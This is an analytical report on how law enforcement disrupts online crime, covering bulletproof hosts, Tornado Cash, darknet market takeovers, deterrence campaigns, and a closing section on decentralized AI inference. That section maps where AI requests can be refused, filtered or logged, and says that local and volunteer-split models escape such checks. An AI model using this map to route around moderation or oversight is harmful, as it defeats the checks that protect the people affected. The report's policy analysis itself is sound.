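The sanctions had little effect on Stark at first, but they made it a crime to supply its successor, which gave the Dutch authorities grounds for the arrests. The Dutch could act because the servers and the suspects were in the Netherlands. Aeza's leaders were in Russia, where police had arrested two of them over BlackSprut rather than for breaking US sanctions.

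Connectivity may be a better choke point than server rental, because a host needs a company willing to carry traffic for its whole network. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* identifies a German carrier that connected Aeza, Virtualine (another large bulletproof host) and several similar businesses. Most of the carrier's work is legitimate. If it dropped these customers, the effect would depend on how many other carriers would take them. That number is presumably smaller than the 394 companies that rented servers to MaxiDed's merchants, but nobody appears to have measured it.

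### When an operator disappears

Alexander Volosovik, a Russian, had sold bulletproof hosting for years under the name "yalishanda" when the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned his company, Media Land, in November 2025. His service kept running through the winter but failed in late April 2026. A customer complained on a cybercrime forum, and the forum banned him.

The likely cause was his house arrest in Russia. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) found a court record showing that a Moscow judge had ordered it in a payment fraud case. The record doesn't mention the Western sanctions, and the US indictment against him remained sealed until July.

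Volosovik's main product was "fast flux", a service that keeps changing which server answers for a customer's domain, so that blocking one server achieves little. In June, Intel 471, which sells information about cybercriminals, rechecked 2,240 of his customers' domains that had been active before he disappeared.

| Customer domains in June 2026 | Number | Share of the original 2,240 |
|---|---|---|
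| Active on the operator's known infrastructure | 1,156 | 52% |
| Active elsewhere | 283 | 13% |
| No longer active | 801 | 36% |

Of the 1,439 domains still active, about 80% were on the old infrastructure. The vendor suggests that someone else may have been running the service, or that customers' existing setups may have kept working with no one in charge. Both are possible because Russian authorities seem to have restricted the man without seizing the servers, which he had rented from 19 hosting companies.

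The share of abuse that stopped may be higher or lower than 36%. Criminals often abandon phishing domains within weeks, and Intel 471 had no comparison group of similar domains at another host. If a fifth of the domains would have lapsed anyway, about 1,790 would have remained active, and the actual number was only 20% below that. The count also leaves out new domains, so a customer who dropped an old phishing site and opened another one elsewhere would count as inactive. On the other hand, a domain can remain active after the crime it served has ended.

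Of the 283 domains that were active elsewhere, 84 had moved to Cloudflare, a large US company that protects and speeds up websites. Intel 471 stresses that this doesn't mean Cloudflare knowingly supports abuse. These customers gave up some protection against complaints, because a mainstream company is more likely to act on them than a bulletproof host. This is still displacement, but it may reduce harm if the sites don't last as long.

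Competitors soon offered replacements. A seller called "reming", reportedly a former reseller for Volosovik, launched a similar service at $80 per domain after the failure. Another seller, "fluxy", had opened a service in late March, a month before Volosovik's failed, so it can't have been a response, although Intel 471 lists it among those filling the gap. Another veteran host, "ccweb", had stopped dealing with the public the previous summer. If others do the same, beginners may struggle to find a host, and researchers will find it harder to count customers.

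### Seizing servers and domains

Dutch police have repeatedly seized servers. They took 127 from the sanctioned host Zservers in February 2025. That November, they seized about 250 physical servers from a service active since 2022, and the seizure took thousands of virtual servers offline, according to TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting service shut down in massive police sting*. In October 2026, they removed about 50 more from a data center in Limburg province.

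The number of servers is a poor measure of what a seizure achieves. MaxiDed promised to deliver a new Linux server within 24 hours, so a customer with backups can recover quickly. Customers without backups lose more. After the raid on Stark's successor, its customers received a notice that the data on their servers was permanently lost. Police may also gain more from the records than from the hardware. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime*, reports that investigators obtained information on more than 3,000 customers from the 50 servers.

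On the same day as the Limburg raid, the FBI seized Virtualine's main web domain. According to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine advertised hosting for "all illegal/black hat activities" except terrorism and child abuse material. But from January 2026 it received repeated notices about a forum selling sexual images of children, and it continued to host the forum and helped the forum's operators build a new site.

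Virtualine had also sold displacement as a service. When police sent a request about a customer, it offered to move the customer's server to a shell company with no visible link to Virtualine and switch it back on. The customer therefore learned from the police request that it was time to move, and after the move a court order naming Virtualine would not cover the server.

*Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) reports a TRM Labs estimate that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit cryptocurrency sent that year to the bulletproof hosts the firm tracks. A Russian drug market accounted for nearly 44% of the direct payments to Virtualine, and a sextortion scheme for nearly 17%. These shares don't measure harm, since a drug market may pay far more for hosting than a small site that does worse harm.

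Virtualine had tried to get around payment controls. It accepted Bitcoin through an option labeled "BTC [NO-AML]", a reference to anti-money-laundering checks, according to Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*. Investigators could still trace some of the payments to criminal groups. Cryptocurrency payments are harder to stop but often leave a public record, so they can help investigators identify a host's customers even where payment companies can't block them.

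The seizure was limited, and the Justice Department did not name or charge the operators. TRM Labs cautioned that an operator can keep working, and customers can keep their servers, after a domain is lost. Booters returned within days of a domain seizure for the same reason.

The password-stealing malware network StealC shows that rebuilding a service can also expose its supplier. In June 2026, police and Microsoft took down hundreds of servers and domains belonging to StealC and other malware. StealC's operators rebuilt, and German investigators traced the new network to its supplier, Virtualine. In November, police took down more than 100 of its servers (Martin, 2026, *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*). Nobody was under arrest after the second operation, so the operators could try again, but they had lost their infrastructure twice in five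 months.

### Software that nobody operates

In all these cases, police could look for an owner or supplier who could disconnect a customer. Tornado Cash, a tool for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, has no such person. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain whose record of payments is public. Users deposit a fixed amount into a shared pool and keep a secret code. Later, they can withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving that they know a valid code, without revealing which deposit it belongs to. Observers can see every deposit and withdrawal but can't directly match them.

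Tornado Cash's pools are smart contracts, programs that the computers running Ethereum execute automatically. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change or stop the main pools. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, citing its use by North Korean hackers, and listed the pools' addresses alongside the service's name.

Companies connected to the software responded quickly. GitHub removed the code the developers had published there and suspended their accounts. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, froze the coins at the listed addresses. Use of the pools fell steeply, but the programs kept running and people kept depositing.

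Deposits may have fallen more than money laundering did, because law-abiding users had the most reason to leave. Suppose a pool receives 100 deposits a week, 30 of them from criminals, and sanctions reduce the total to 40, with 25 from criminals. Deposits have fallen by 60% but laundering by only 17%, and the criminals' share has risen from 30% to about 63%. But the remaining criminals lose some protection, because each withdrawal could now match any of 40 deposits instead of 100. Having fewer users would weaken Tor's anonymity in a similar way.

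Ethereum's block builders, the participants who choose which transactions go into each new block, were another possible choke point. Some began to leave out transactions involving the sanctioned addresses. But a transaction needs only one willing builder. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if a share c of blocks excludes a transaction, and each block is equally likely to come from a builder who refuses, the average wait is

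12 / (1 − c) seconds.

If 80% of blocks exclude a transaction, the user waits a minute, and if 99% exclude it, the user waits 20 minutes. On a network like this, refusing a transaction only delays it unless everyone refuses.

In November 2024 a US federal appeals court also ruled against the sanctions, finding that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, which cover the property of foreign persons. The judges reasoned that the unchangeable pools aren't property because nobody can own or control them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

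Prosecutors had more success against the developers. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Pertsev argued that he wasn't responsible for what an autonomous program did, but the judges disagreed because he and his colleagues had designed it to work that way. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

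These cases may discourage programmers from writing or maintaining similar tools, and a count of deposits wouldn't measure that effect. The cases could not shut down the existing pools because the developers no longer had any way to do so.

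## What infiltration, arrests and warnings achieve

When police close a site, most of its customers are free to go elsewhere. Police can also act against the customers, by secretly running a site, arresting people identified from its records or warning people before they buy. Total trade is a poor measure of how well these methods work, because an arrest can end the abuse of a child even if other people go on sharing the same files.

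### Operation Bayonet

AlphaBay was the largest darknet market of 2017, with more than 40,000 vendors and 200,000 buyers by the US government's count. Hansa was far smaller. Operation Bayonet targeted both, and police planned it around the expectation that AlphaBay's users would move. Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, give most of the sequence:

1. A tip about the location of Hansa's server led to a yearlong investigation and the arrest of its administrators in Germany. On June 20 Dutch police took over the site and ran it in their place.
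2. The police turned off the encryption of personal messages, which let them read details such as buyers' street addresses.
3. In early July the FBI took AlphaBay offline, and police in Thailand arrested Alexandre Cazes, its alleged administrator. The FBI did not announce its role, so many users assumed that the operators had stolen their money.
4. AlphaBay's users moved to Hansa, where sales more than doubled the following week.
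5. On July 20 the Dutch police closed Hansa and revealed that they had been running it.

The secrecy worked. For *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, Bradley and Stringhini read thousands of Reddit comments from that month and found that Hansa was the most recommended replacement for AlphaBay. News of Cazes's arrest and his death in custody reached the forums on July 13, but nobody there predicted that Hansa would close. So many people tried to join Hansa that it temporarily suspended new accounts.

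According to TalkingDrugs, a drug policy site critical of the operation, the Dutch police collected information on more than 10,000 users and passed it to Europol, the EU's police agency. The early follow-up in the Netherlands reached far fewer people. The Next Web reports that police arrested about a dozen of Hansa's top dealers soon after the takeover and visited 37 Dutch buyers a few months later. They took one buyer who had ordered 150 ecstasy pills into custody and let the others off with a warning. Forum users had predicted that police would mostly leave small buyers alone.

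### Vendors who resurfaced on Dream Market

Dream Market became the largest market after the closures. Van Wegberg and Verburgh identified 220 vendors who registered on its forum in July and August 2017 and looked up their usernames and encryption keys in a search engine covering many markets.

| Earlier history of the 220 vendors | Share |
|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% |
| Hansa only | 2% |
| Both | 8% |
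| None found | 40% |

The paper's text gives AlphaBay's share as 40%, but its chart shows 50%. Only 50% fits the paper's count of 131 vendors with a known history.

Of those 131, two-thirds had kept the same name and key, 20% had changed only their key, 8% only their name and 6% both. The researchers were more struck by the 89 vendors with no history, whose numbers grew just after Hansa closed, while arrivals from AlphaBay leveled off. They suspect many were experienced sellers who had abandoned their old identities and the reviews they had built up over months or years. A few vendors had tried to do this but left traces that exposed them.

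The authors call these the first signs of a "game-changing" intervention, because few Hansa vendors simply moved to another market. But Hansa had few vendors to begin with. Police records list 1,733, so the four or so who appeared on Dream were about 1 in 400 of them. The 110 who came only from AlphaBay were also between 1 in 300 and 1 in 400 of that market's vendors. The comparison is crude, since many vendors sold on both markets, but it doesn't suggest that Hansa's vendors were less willing to move. There is also no figure for how many unknown vendors joined Dream in an ordinary month, so the 89 could include many real beginners.

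The share of vendors who changed a name or key is also uncertain. *Examining the Effects of Operation Bayonet on Dream Market*, an earlier fact sheet on the same research by van Wegberg, Verburgh and colleagues, put it at 46% of 117 vendors, or about 54. The later paper covers two more weeks and 14 more vendors, but its figure is 34%, or only about 45 vendors. The researchers must have reclassified some vendors.

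### Trade recovered, but did trust?

In *A distributed resilience among darknet markets?*, Dittus (2017) estimated weekly sales from buyer reviews and found that total trade returned to its previous level less than a month after Operation Bayonet. By that measure, the operation was no more effective than earlier takedowns.

However, the sales data he presents end in July, at most 11 days after Hansa closed, and buyers often post a review days or weeks after a purchase. Many of the last reviews must therefore concern orders placed before buyers knew Hansa was a trap. The data show that trade survived the loss of AlphaBay, but they cover too short a period to show whether the revelation about Hansa deterred people.

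Lost trust could matter even if sales recovered fully. A vendor who starts again under a new name has to win customers without reviews, perhaps by charging less. Buyers may place smaller orders, or deal directly with a seller they already know, which takes the sale out of the market data. After Hansa closed, forum users suspected that the next recommended market would also be a police trap, and they struggled to agree on one. Displacement depends on people being willing to move quickly to a new site, so lasting suspicion would make later closures more effective.

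Forum comments suggest a modest effect. In the days after AlphaBay vanished, while its fate was still unknown, nine of 132 comments (7%) about whether to keep trading came from people who planned to stop or take a break. After police involvement became known, about 15% of those who stated a plan said they would stop. The two figures come from different people, who were stating intentions on a public forum where nobody could check whether they had ever bought anything.

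The suspicion doesn't seem to have lasted. When police closed Archetyp in 2025, its customers rushed to the biggest remaining market, as AlphaBay's had. Ladegaard, a sociologist who studies these markets, found that after police shut down two big ones, many sellers moved to other markets and kept earning well.

### Operation TorNado

Police can use a seized market's records long after its customers have moved elsewhere. On November 12, 2026, US and European authorities announced the results of Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026. According to *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026), investigators arrested 354 people who had traded on five markets that were already offline: Archetyp, Bohemia, Nemesis, Kingdom and Tor2Door.

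Fourteen countries took part. The United States made 132 of the arrests, the United Kingdom 59, Hungary 45 and Germany 41. King (2026), in *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*, notes that Montenegro made no arrests and only visited a suspect. Finland made one arrest but questioned people 159 times, so the number of arrests understates how many people the police contacted.

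Operation RapTor, which led to 270 arrests by May 2025, had already drawn on four of the five markets, so investigators were still finding suspects from the same markets more than a year after the first round of arrests. Security Affairs' *Operation RapTor led to the arrest of 270 dark web vendors* quotes Europol calling a takedown "the beginning of follow-up investigations". Eurojust describes an earlier operation in which police arrested 150 people after German authorities had seized a market's servers.

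TorNado's investigators also pursued people on forums, single-vendor shops and messaging services, so not all of the arrests came from seized records. One of the American cases involved a group accused of selling drugs through a Telegram channel.

The arrests reached a small share of the trade. Archetyp alone had 3,200 vendors and more than 600,000 users. If all 354 people arrested had been Archetyp vendors, police would have caught 11% of its vendors. If they had been a random selection of its users, each user's risk of arrest would have been about 1 in 1,700 over 18 months. Vendors presumably faced a much higher risk than that, because police choose their targets. US police seized 4.8 metric tons of drugs, about 36 kilograms per arrest, while European police seized 950 kilograms, under five per arrest. This suggests the American cases involved larger sellers, though the mix of drugs may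 explain part of the gap.

Police also seized more than €210 million in cash and cryptocurrency. That is nearly as much as Archetyp's recorded sales over five years, although some of the cryptocurrency had probably risen in value since its owners earned it.

There is no estimate of how much trade the operation prevented. Drug listings on the main English-language markets passed their earlier level while TorNado was still under way, but they might have grown faster without it. Lahousse (2026) reports in *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen* that Europol itself expects markets to adapt after each action. The evidence on individual sellers is a little more encouraging. Ladegaard found that after police arrested a leading MDMA seller, other sellers filled most but not all of the gap.

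### How police identify Tor users

Tor hides a user's internet address, but a drug dealer also has to collect money, send parcels and talk to customers. In most well-known cases, according to official accounts and court records, investigators identified the suspect through one of these activities or through a server that police controlled.

| Who police identified | What led to the identification |
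|---|---|
| Silk Road's founder, 2013 | Old forum posts, one with his personal email address |
| Visitors to Playpen, a CSAM site, 2015 | Police control of the site, and software that made visitors' computers reveal their addresses |
| A Silk Road 2.0 staff member, 2015 | An attack on the Tor network by university researchers, whose data the FBI obtained by subpoena |
| AlphaBay's alleged administrator, 2017 | His personal email address in the market's early welcome messages |
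| Hansa's administrators, 2017 | A tip about the location of the server |
| Suspects in Operation RapTor, 2025 | Data from seized markets |
| Dream Market's alleged main administrator, 2026 | Payments from old accounts |

Only one of these seven cases depended on a weakness in the network itself. This doesn't establish how often that happens, because famous cases are not a random sample and police don't always reveal how an investigation began. Reason's *Five Lessons from the Hansa and AlphaBay Busts* raises the possibility of parallel construction, in which investigators find a second route to the same evidence and present only that one in court. In 2024, several years after the arrest of an administrator of the abuse forum Boystown, the German public broadcaster NDR reported that police had traced the administrator by monitoring Tor relays. Attacks on the network are probably more common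 than court records suggest, but they are expensive and police have easier options.

Hansa's records suggest how many easier options there are. Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg (2021), in *Risky Business?*, examined the security habits of all 1,733 vendors. Almost 40% had not turned on two-step login, and about 17% used a password found in public collections of leaked passwords. At least 10% sent their earnings straight to mainstream cryptocurrency exchanges, which often hold customers' names and have to answer subpoenas.

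The most successful drug sellers had some of the best passwords, yet nearly half of them cashed out in this traceable way. Sellers of stolen cards and hacking tools might be expected to know more about security, but they were less careful than drug dealers overall. The authors suggest that these sellers saw less risk of prosecution. The findings show weaknesses that police could have used, but not how many vendors they caught, and sellers may have become more careful after Bayonet.

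A payment record can also expose someone years after they stopped offending. Dream Market closed voluntarily in 2019. Courts had convicted several of its staff, but police never identified the main administrator. The IRS's *German citizen charged with laundering funds linked to prominent darknet marketplace* (2026) alleges that in late 2022 Owe Martin Andresen moved commission money that had not moved since the closure. He allegedly spent some of it on gold bars delivered to his home. Police arrested him in May 2026, and he has not been convicted. In the Archetyp case, investigators told The Record that they had spent years tracing money and digital evidence.

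### Lawsuits and arrests on file-sharing networks

On file-sharing networks, investigators can record a peer's address without any of this work. Between 2003 and 2008, the US recording industry used such addresses to sue or threaten to sue about 35,000 people. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, one of the few who went to trial, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs.

The average risk was tiny all the same. Suppose 20 million Americans were sharing music, and the industry pursued 7,000 of them a year for $4,000 each. The expected cost of sharing was then

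7,000 / 20,000,000 × $4,000 = $1.40 a year,

or less than the price of two songs on iTunes.

People did react to the lawsuits at first. In Pew Internet Project surveys, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in spring 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, after the first suits, then rose to 18% by early 2004. Some of the fall may have come from people who kept downloading but stopped admitting it.

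The evidence from Sweden is better because researchers could measure behavior directly. In April 2009, a new law made it easier for copyright owners to identify who was behind an internet address. The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, and estimated that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. Both effects then almost disappeared, which they attribute to weak enforcement. A legal threat can evidently change many people's behavior, but only until they notice that it is rarely carried out.

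Sharing CSAM carries far heavier penalties, and here too police reach only a small share of offenders. A national survey of US police estimated about 4,900 arrests for possessing CSAM in 2009. If everyone arrested had used Gnutella, their number would equal 2% of the 244,920 US computers that shared known CSAM there in one year soon afterward. The true share was lower, since many of those arrested had used other services.

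The file-sharing trade in CSAM declined between 2011 and 2014, but no study separates the effect of arrests from that of users moving to Tor or other services. These arrests can be valuable even if they don't reduce the trade, since almost one in ten of those arrested had also sexually abused children in person. Some arrests on Tor have also removed people who ran abuse sites or were active on them. HSToday's *Justice Department’s ‘Operation Grayskull’ Dismantles Multiple Dark Web Child Exploitation Sites* reports 18 convictions connected with four sites, with sentences totaling more than 300 years.

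### Search adverts, court cases and a life sentence

Arresting everyone is impossible, so police also try to frighten or persuade people out of offending. The results vary a great deal.

| Publicity or warning | Audience | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| British search adverts, 2017–18 | People in the UK searching for booters | Attacks on UK addresses stopped growing for about six months |
| Sentencing in six booter and botnet cases, 2017–18 | News readers and booter users | Attacks fell after two, with no clear fall after the other four |
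| Conviction and life sentence of Silk Road's founder, 2015 | News readers | Revenue at two drug markets rose |
| Redesigned warnings on Ahmia, 2025 | People searching for CSAM | No detectable fall in searches |

The first two rows come from *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show people in the UK who searched for booters a warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. The researchers counted attacks on UK addresses as a stand-in for purchases by British customers, many of whom attack other gamers in the same country. They used the United States for comparison.

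In 2017 attacks were rising in the UK and the US, with trends of 3.2 and 5.3 respectively on a common index. During the advertising campaign, the UK trend fell to −0.1 while the US trend rose to 6.8. UK attacks stayed flat until August, two months after the adverts ended, then jumped and began to grow again.

This is good evidence by the standards of the field, but the adverts weren't the only action against booters in Britain around that time. On December 19, days before the adverts started, a court sentenced a British 19-year-old for offenses connected with a large booter called vDOS, and attacks on UK addresses fell by 20% for three weeks. In April 2018 police shut down another booter, Webstresser, and planned visits or warnings for 250 of its British users. Neither event obviously explains why attacks stayed flat for six months, but together they may have contributed.

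The evidence on court cases is weaker. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell below the level their model predicted, then matched these to events in the news. There were many events to choose from, so some matches could be coincidences. The longest effect they found, a fall of about 30% for 13 weeks, followed the closure of a popular forum's booter section, where operators had advertised. Vu and colleagues later found a shorter effect from the booter seizures of 2022.

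Publicity about enforcement seems to have increased the online drug trade. In *We know where you are, what you are doing*, Ladegaard tracked two markets daily for ten months. Trade rose after periods of heavy media coverage of police work and after Silk Road's founder was convicted and sentenced to life. According to TalkingDrugs, Ladegaard estimated that together these raised trade from $100,000 to $250,000 a day within two weeks.

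The sentence may not have caused all of that. The market Evolution collapsed between the conviction in February 2015 and the sentence in May, so its customers were looking for another market. But publicity can raise sales even if it scares existing customers. Suppose 1,000 people use a market and a famous trial persuades 200 of them to quit. If 100,000 others learn from the news that such markets exist, and 1% of them try this one, it ends up with 1,800 customers.

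The British adverts avoided this problem because only people who were already searching for a booter saw them. Those people also may not have known that booters are illegal. Richard Clayton, one of the researchers, told KrebsOnSecurity (2020) that many booters claim to be lawful and that would-be customers are eager to believe it. People who buy heroin on an onion service already know it's illegal, and they can't infer much about the risk of buying a few grams from a founder's life sentence. Most people searching for CSAM probably also know that it is a crime.

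The timing and content of the message seem to matter as well as the audience. Booter customers may be easier to deter because they are young and not very committed, but that can't be the full explanation, because news of court cases had no consistent effect on them either.

A warning can also show how little the police intend to do. In Operation Hyperion in late 2016, police in several countries wrote to, phoned or visited suspected users of darknet markets. Swedish police alone reported contacting 3,000. Bradley and Stringhini found that forum users considered this mild and took it as a sign that police couldn't make arrests. After Hansa closed, some cited Hyperion as a reason not to worry about the seized data. But many users reported that the police were relying on information about purchases from before 2014, so some of the people contacted may have since stopped buying and left the forums.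 The posts may therefore not be good evidence of how those people reacted.

### Objections to police running illegal services

While Dutch police ran Hansa, they let people sell dangerous drugs there. The site banned fentanyl only on July 18, four weeks into police control. Forum users called the operation hypocritical. Their objection is serious, despite their obvious interest in making it, because someone may have died from drugs bought on a market that police could have closed a month earlier.

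The best defense of keeping Hansa open is that most of those buyers would have bought the same drugs elsewhere, and the evidence on displacement supports this. But if nearly every sale would have moved to another market, closing Hansa also did little to reduce drug sales. The case for the operation therefore has to rest on the arrests and the lost trust, which researchers have measured least well.

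The defense is harder to accept for CSAM. In 2015 the FBI seized Playpen and kept it running for 13 days, while visitors could still view and share images. Each viewing is a further violation of the child, whether or not the viewer could have found the image on another site. The FBI credited the investigation with at least 350 arrests in the United States and with identifying or rescuing 55 American children. That is a much stronger result than anyone has shown for Hansa, but people can reasonably disagree about whether it justified keeping the site running.

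Defendants in the Playpen cases argued that the government's conduct was outrageous and that its warrant was invalid because a magistrate in Virginia had authorized searches of computers across the country. Several judges agreed that the warrant was invalid, but most allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. In one case, prosecutors dropped the charges rather than reveal how the government's software worked. Keeping methods secret can therefore prevent convictions as well as limit a defendant's ability to challenge the evidence.

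Entrapment is a weaker objection than privacy, since Hansa's users came to trade drugs without any persuasion from the police. The police also held data on inactive buyers, who Van de Laarschot and van Wegberg note made up more than 87% of Hansa's users, with no evidence of illegal behavior.

The Record's *UK National Crime Agency reveals it ran fake DDoS-for-hire sites* describes how the agency ran fake attack services, known as booters, that let people register but gave them no means of attack. Sites like these could spread the same suspicion as Hansa did without hurting anyone. But they produce much weaker evidence, because registering with a booter is not an offense in the UK.

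## How decentralized AI inference works and what is known of its misuse

Police who seized Hansa and Archetyp obtained records of who had traded there. A request to an AI model leaves similar records only if somebody between the user and the model keeps them. In decentralized inference, independently owned machines run the model, and the route a request takes to them determines who could read or refuse it.

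Suppose someone wants a large open-weight model to summarize a contract. They could send the contract to a company that passes requests to other people's machines, use a model split across several volunteers' computers, or run the model at home.

| | Company gateway | Model split across volunteers | Model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse the user | The gateway or the machine's owner | Each volunteer, for their own machine only | Nobody |
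| Who can read the request | The gateway and the machine's owner, unless encryption prevents it | The volunteer who receives it first, possibly others | Only the user |
| Who knows who paid | The gateway and its payment company | Nobody, if the service is free | Nobody |
| Whom a court could order to act | The gateway and the machine's owner | Individual volunteers, the software's developers | The user |

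### A marketplace behind a company's gateway

OpenRouter is a company that gives its customers one account for models running at many competing providers. A request goes through these steps:

1. The user's app sends the prompt to OpenRouter with a key that identifies the account.
2. OpenRouter picks a provider that offers the requested model and forwards the prompt.
3. The provider runs the model on its own or rented machines and sends back the answer.
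4. OpenRouter passes the answer to the app, counts the tokens (the word fragments that the model reads and writes) and charges the account.

Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, puts OpenRouter's traffic at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. The company can close a customer's account or drop a provider, and a court can order it to hand over whatever records it keeps. OpenRouter dropped three providers in November 2026, after the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who tried to use them.

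OpenRouter chooses its providers, so it isn't a permissionless network. But a similar company can sit between users and a network that any machine can join, and users who know no other way to reach the network are then subject to that company's rules. There may also be more than one intermediary. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) examines how relays, which resell access to other companies' models, affect the answers, the bill and what the model's tools may do.

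Some providers now offer private inference, in which the user's software encrypts the prompt so that only a protected machine at the provider can decrypt it. The machine's hardware signs a certificate identifying the exact code it is running, which the user's software can check before sending anything. A gateway between the user and the provider forwards the encrypted prompt but can't read it. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was also testing private inference, so the method isn't limited to decentralized networks.

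A provider of private inference could still moderate use by running a filter inside the protected machine, and the certificate would let outsiders confirm that the filter was there. But the provider's staff couldn't search old prompts for misuse that the filter had missed, and police would have little to seize.

### Networks that pay in tokens

Bittensor pays the owners of machines in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, with no company handling the payments. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active subnets in March 2026, each a market for one kind of AI work, such as writing text or generating images. A subnet has up to 256 participants. Miners run the models, and validators score the miners' answers. The software creates new TAO and shares it out according to the scores, with 41% going to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. In March 2026, all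 TAO had a market value of about $3.4 billion.

Because this income is newly created currency, it doesn't come directly from the people who send requests. A payment company that refused to serve those users wouldn't reduce the income unless the loss of customers lowered TAO's price. Cryptocurrency exchanges might be a better choke point, since miners presumably have to sell some TAO to pay for electricity and hardware.

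Validators have to catch miners who save money by running a cheaper model than the one they advertise. They can't simply rerun a prompt and compare the text, because two honest machines may round their calculations differently and give different answers. Several research groups have proposed statistical tests that allow for this, and *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), a paper on a peer-to-peer inference system, cites some of them. Even a perfect test has to run often enough. If validators check a random share q of answers, a miner who cheats every time escapes detection through n answers with probability

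(1 − q)ⁿ.

At a 1% checking rate, the miner has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 answers.

These checks don't detect abuse. A miner who correctly answers a request for a phishing email passes them, and one who refuses might lose income if a validator scores the refusal as a poor answer.

It's also unclear how decentralized such networks are. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) reviews the main projects and concludes that many copy the structure of centralized AI services and add payments and voting in tokens. Of the ten projects it compares, only Cortex runs its AI models on a blockchain. The others do all or most of their computing off the blockchain, on ordinary machines.

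When an AI model runs outside the blockchain, the blockchain records the payment, but a particular machine has to produce the answer. The machine's owner can turn it off or obey a court order. This is a major difference from Tornado Cash, whose pools nobody can shut down.

The people who set up a token network often keep some influence over it. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build the core software and issue the currency, while miners supply the machines. On Bittensor, each subnet's owner also takes a share of newly issued TAO. The number of machines is therefore a poor measure of who controls a network. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) uses a more relevant one, the share of wallets that would have to collude to gain majority control of a subnet.

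### A model split across volunteers' machines

Petals is the best-known system for running a model that is too large for any one volunteer's computer. It was built around BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up 352 gigabytes, more than ten times the memory of a high-end consumer graphics card. BLOOM's layers, like those of similar models, process the text one after another, so each volunteer can hold a few consecutive layers.

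The user's software first turns the prompt into lists of numbers. It then uses a distributed hash table to find volunteers who hold the necessary layers, as a BitTorrent program does to find peers. Each volunteer's machine runs its layers and passes the result to the next, until the last machine returns its result to the user's software, which picks the next token. The process repeats for each further token. *Parallax* (2025), which describes a competing system, notes that Petals has no global scheduler to assign requests, so there is no central point at which someone could refuse them.

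Volunteers receive the prompt as numbers instead of text, but the first volunteer can recover the words by looking up the numbers in the model's public vocabulary table. Volunteers further down the chain would find this harder. A volunteer who wanted to refuse abusive requests would therefore have to be near the start of the chain or use software to reconstruct the text. If one refused, the user could switch to another volunteer who holds the same layers.

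Volunteers could disable the whole service more easily than they could block one user. Suppose ten groups of three volunteers each hold a different tenth of the model, and each volunteer has an even chance of leaving. A group loses all three members with probability 1/8, so the chance that every part of the model is still available is

(1 − 1/8)¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

A remaining volunteer can download a missing part and fill the gap, but that takes time and a machine with enough memory.

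Petals had more than 800 active machines at its peak, according to *SwarmHarness* (2026), and didn't pay their owners. Yandex Research's *Petals* says a volunteer can join by typing two commands, but the platform works only while it has enough graphics cards to handle the requests. Joining Mesh LLM, a newer project, takes only one command, which Mesh LLM's *mesh-llm* describes as joining "the best public mesh". Mesh LLM was still at an early stage in September 2026.

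### A volunteer network with a gatekeeper

AI Horde also runs on volunteers' machines, but every request passes through a central coordinator. Each volunteer runs a complete model and handles whole requests. AI Horde's creator, dbzer0, writes in *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion* that people have tried to use the network to generate CSAM since it began, and that trying to stop them took weeks of work.

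The network checks image requests twice. The coordinator scans the prompt before passing it on. The volunteer's machine then scans the finished picture and censors it if there are signs of both a child and sexual content. Users may ask for either one alone, so the filter has to find both. dbzer0 reports few false positives, mostly in anime, where adult women often look very young, but doesn't give an error rate.

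The coordinator also limits who can contribute machines. After an attack on the text service, dbzer0's *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update* announced that volunteers running text models could no longer connect through a VPN unless they were trusted users, and that untrusted users could add only three machines. Anyone who wants to host a custom image model has to ask the moderators for permission.

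A network can use volunteers' hardware and still refuse requests, as AI Horde does. It refuses them partly because volunteers don't want such images on their computers. Petals' volunteers have less reason to worry because their computers handle only intermediate numbers.

### A model at home

Programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp run open-weight models on a personal computer. Once the user has downloaded a model, prompts can stay on the machine, where nobody else can refuse or record them. Ollama can also forward requests to models in the cloud, so someone using it isn't necessarily running the model locally.

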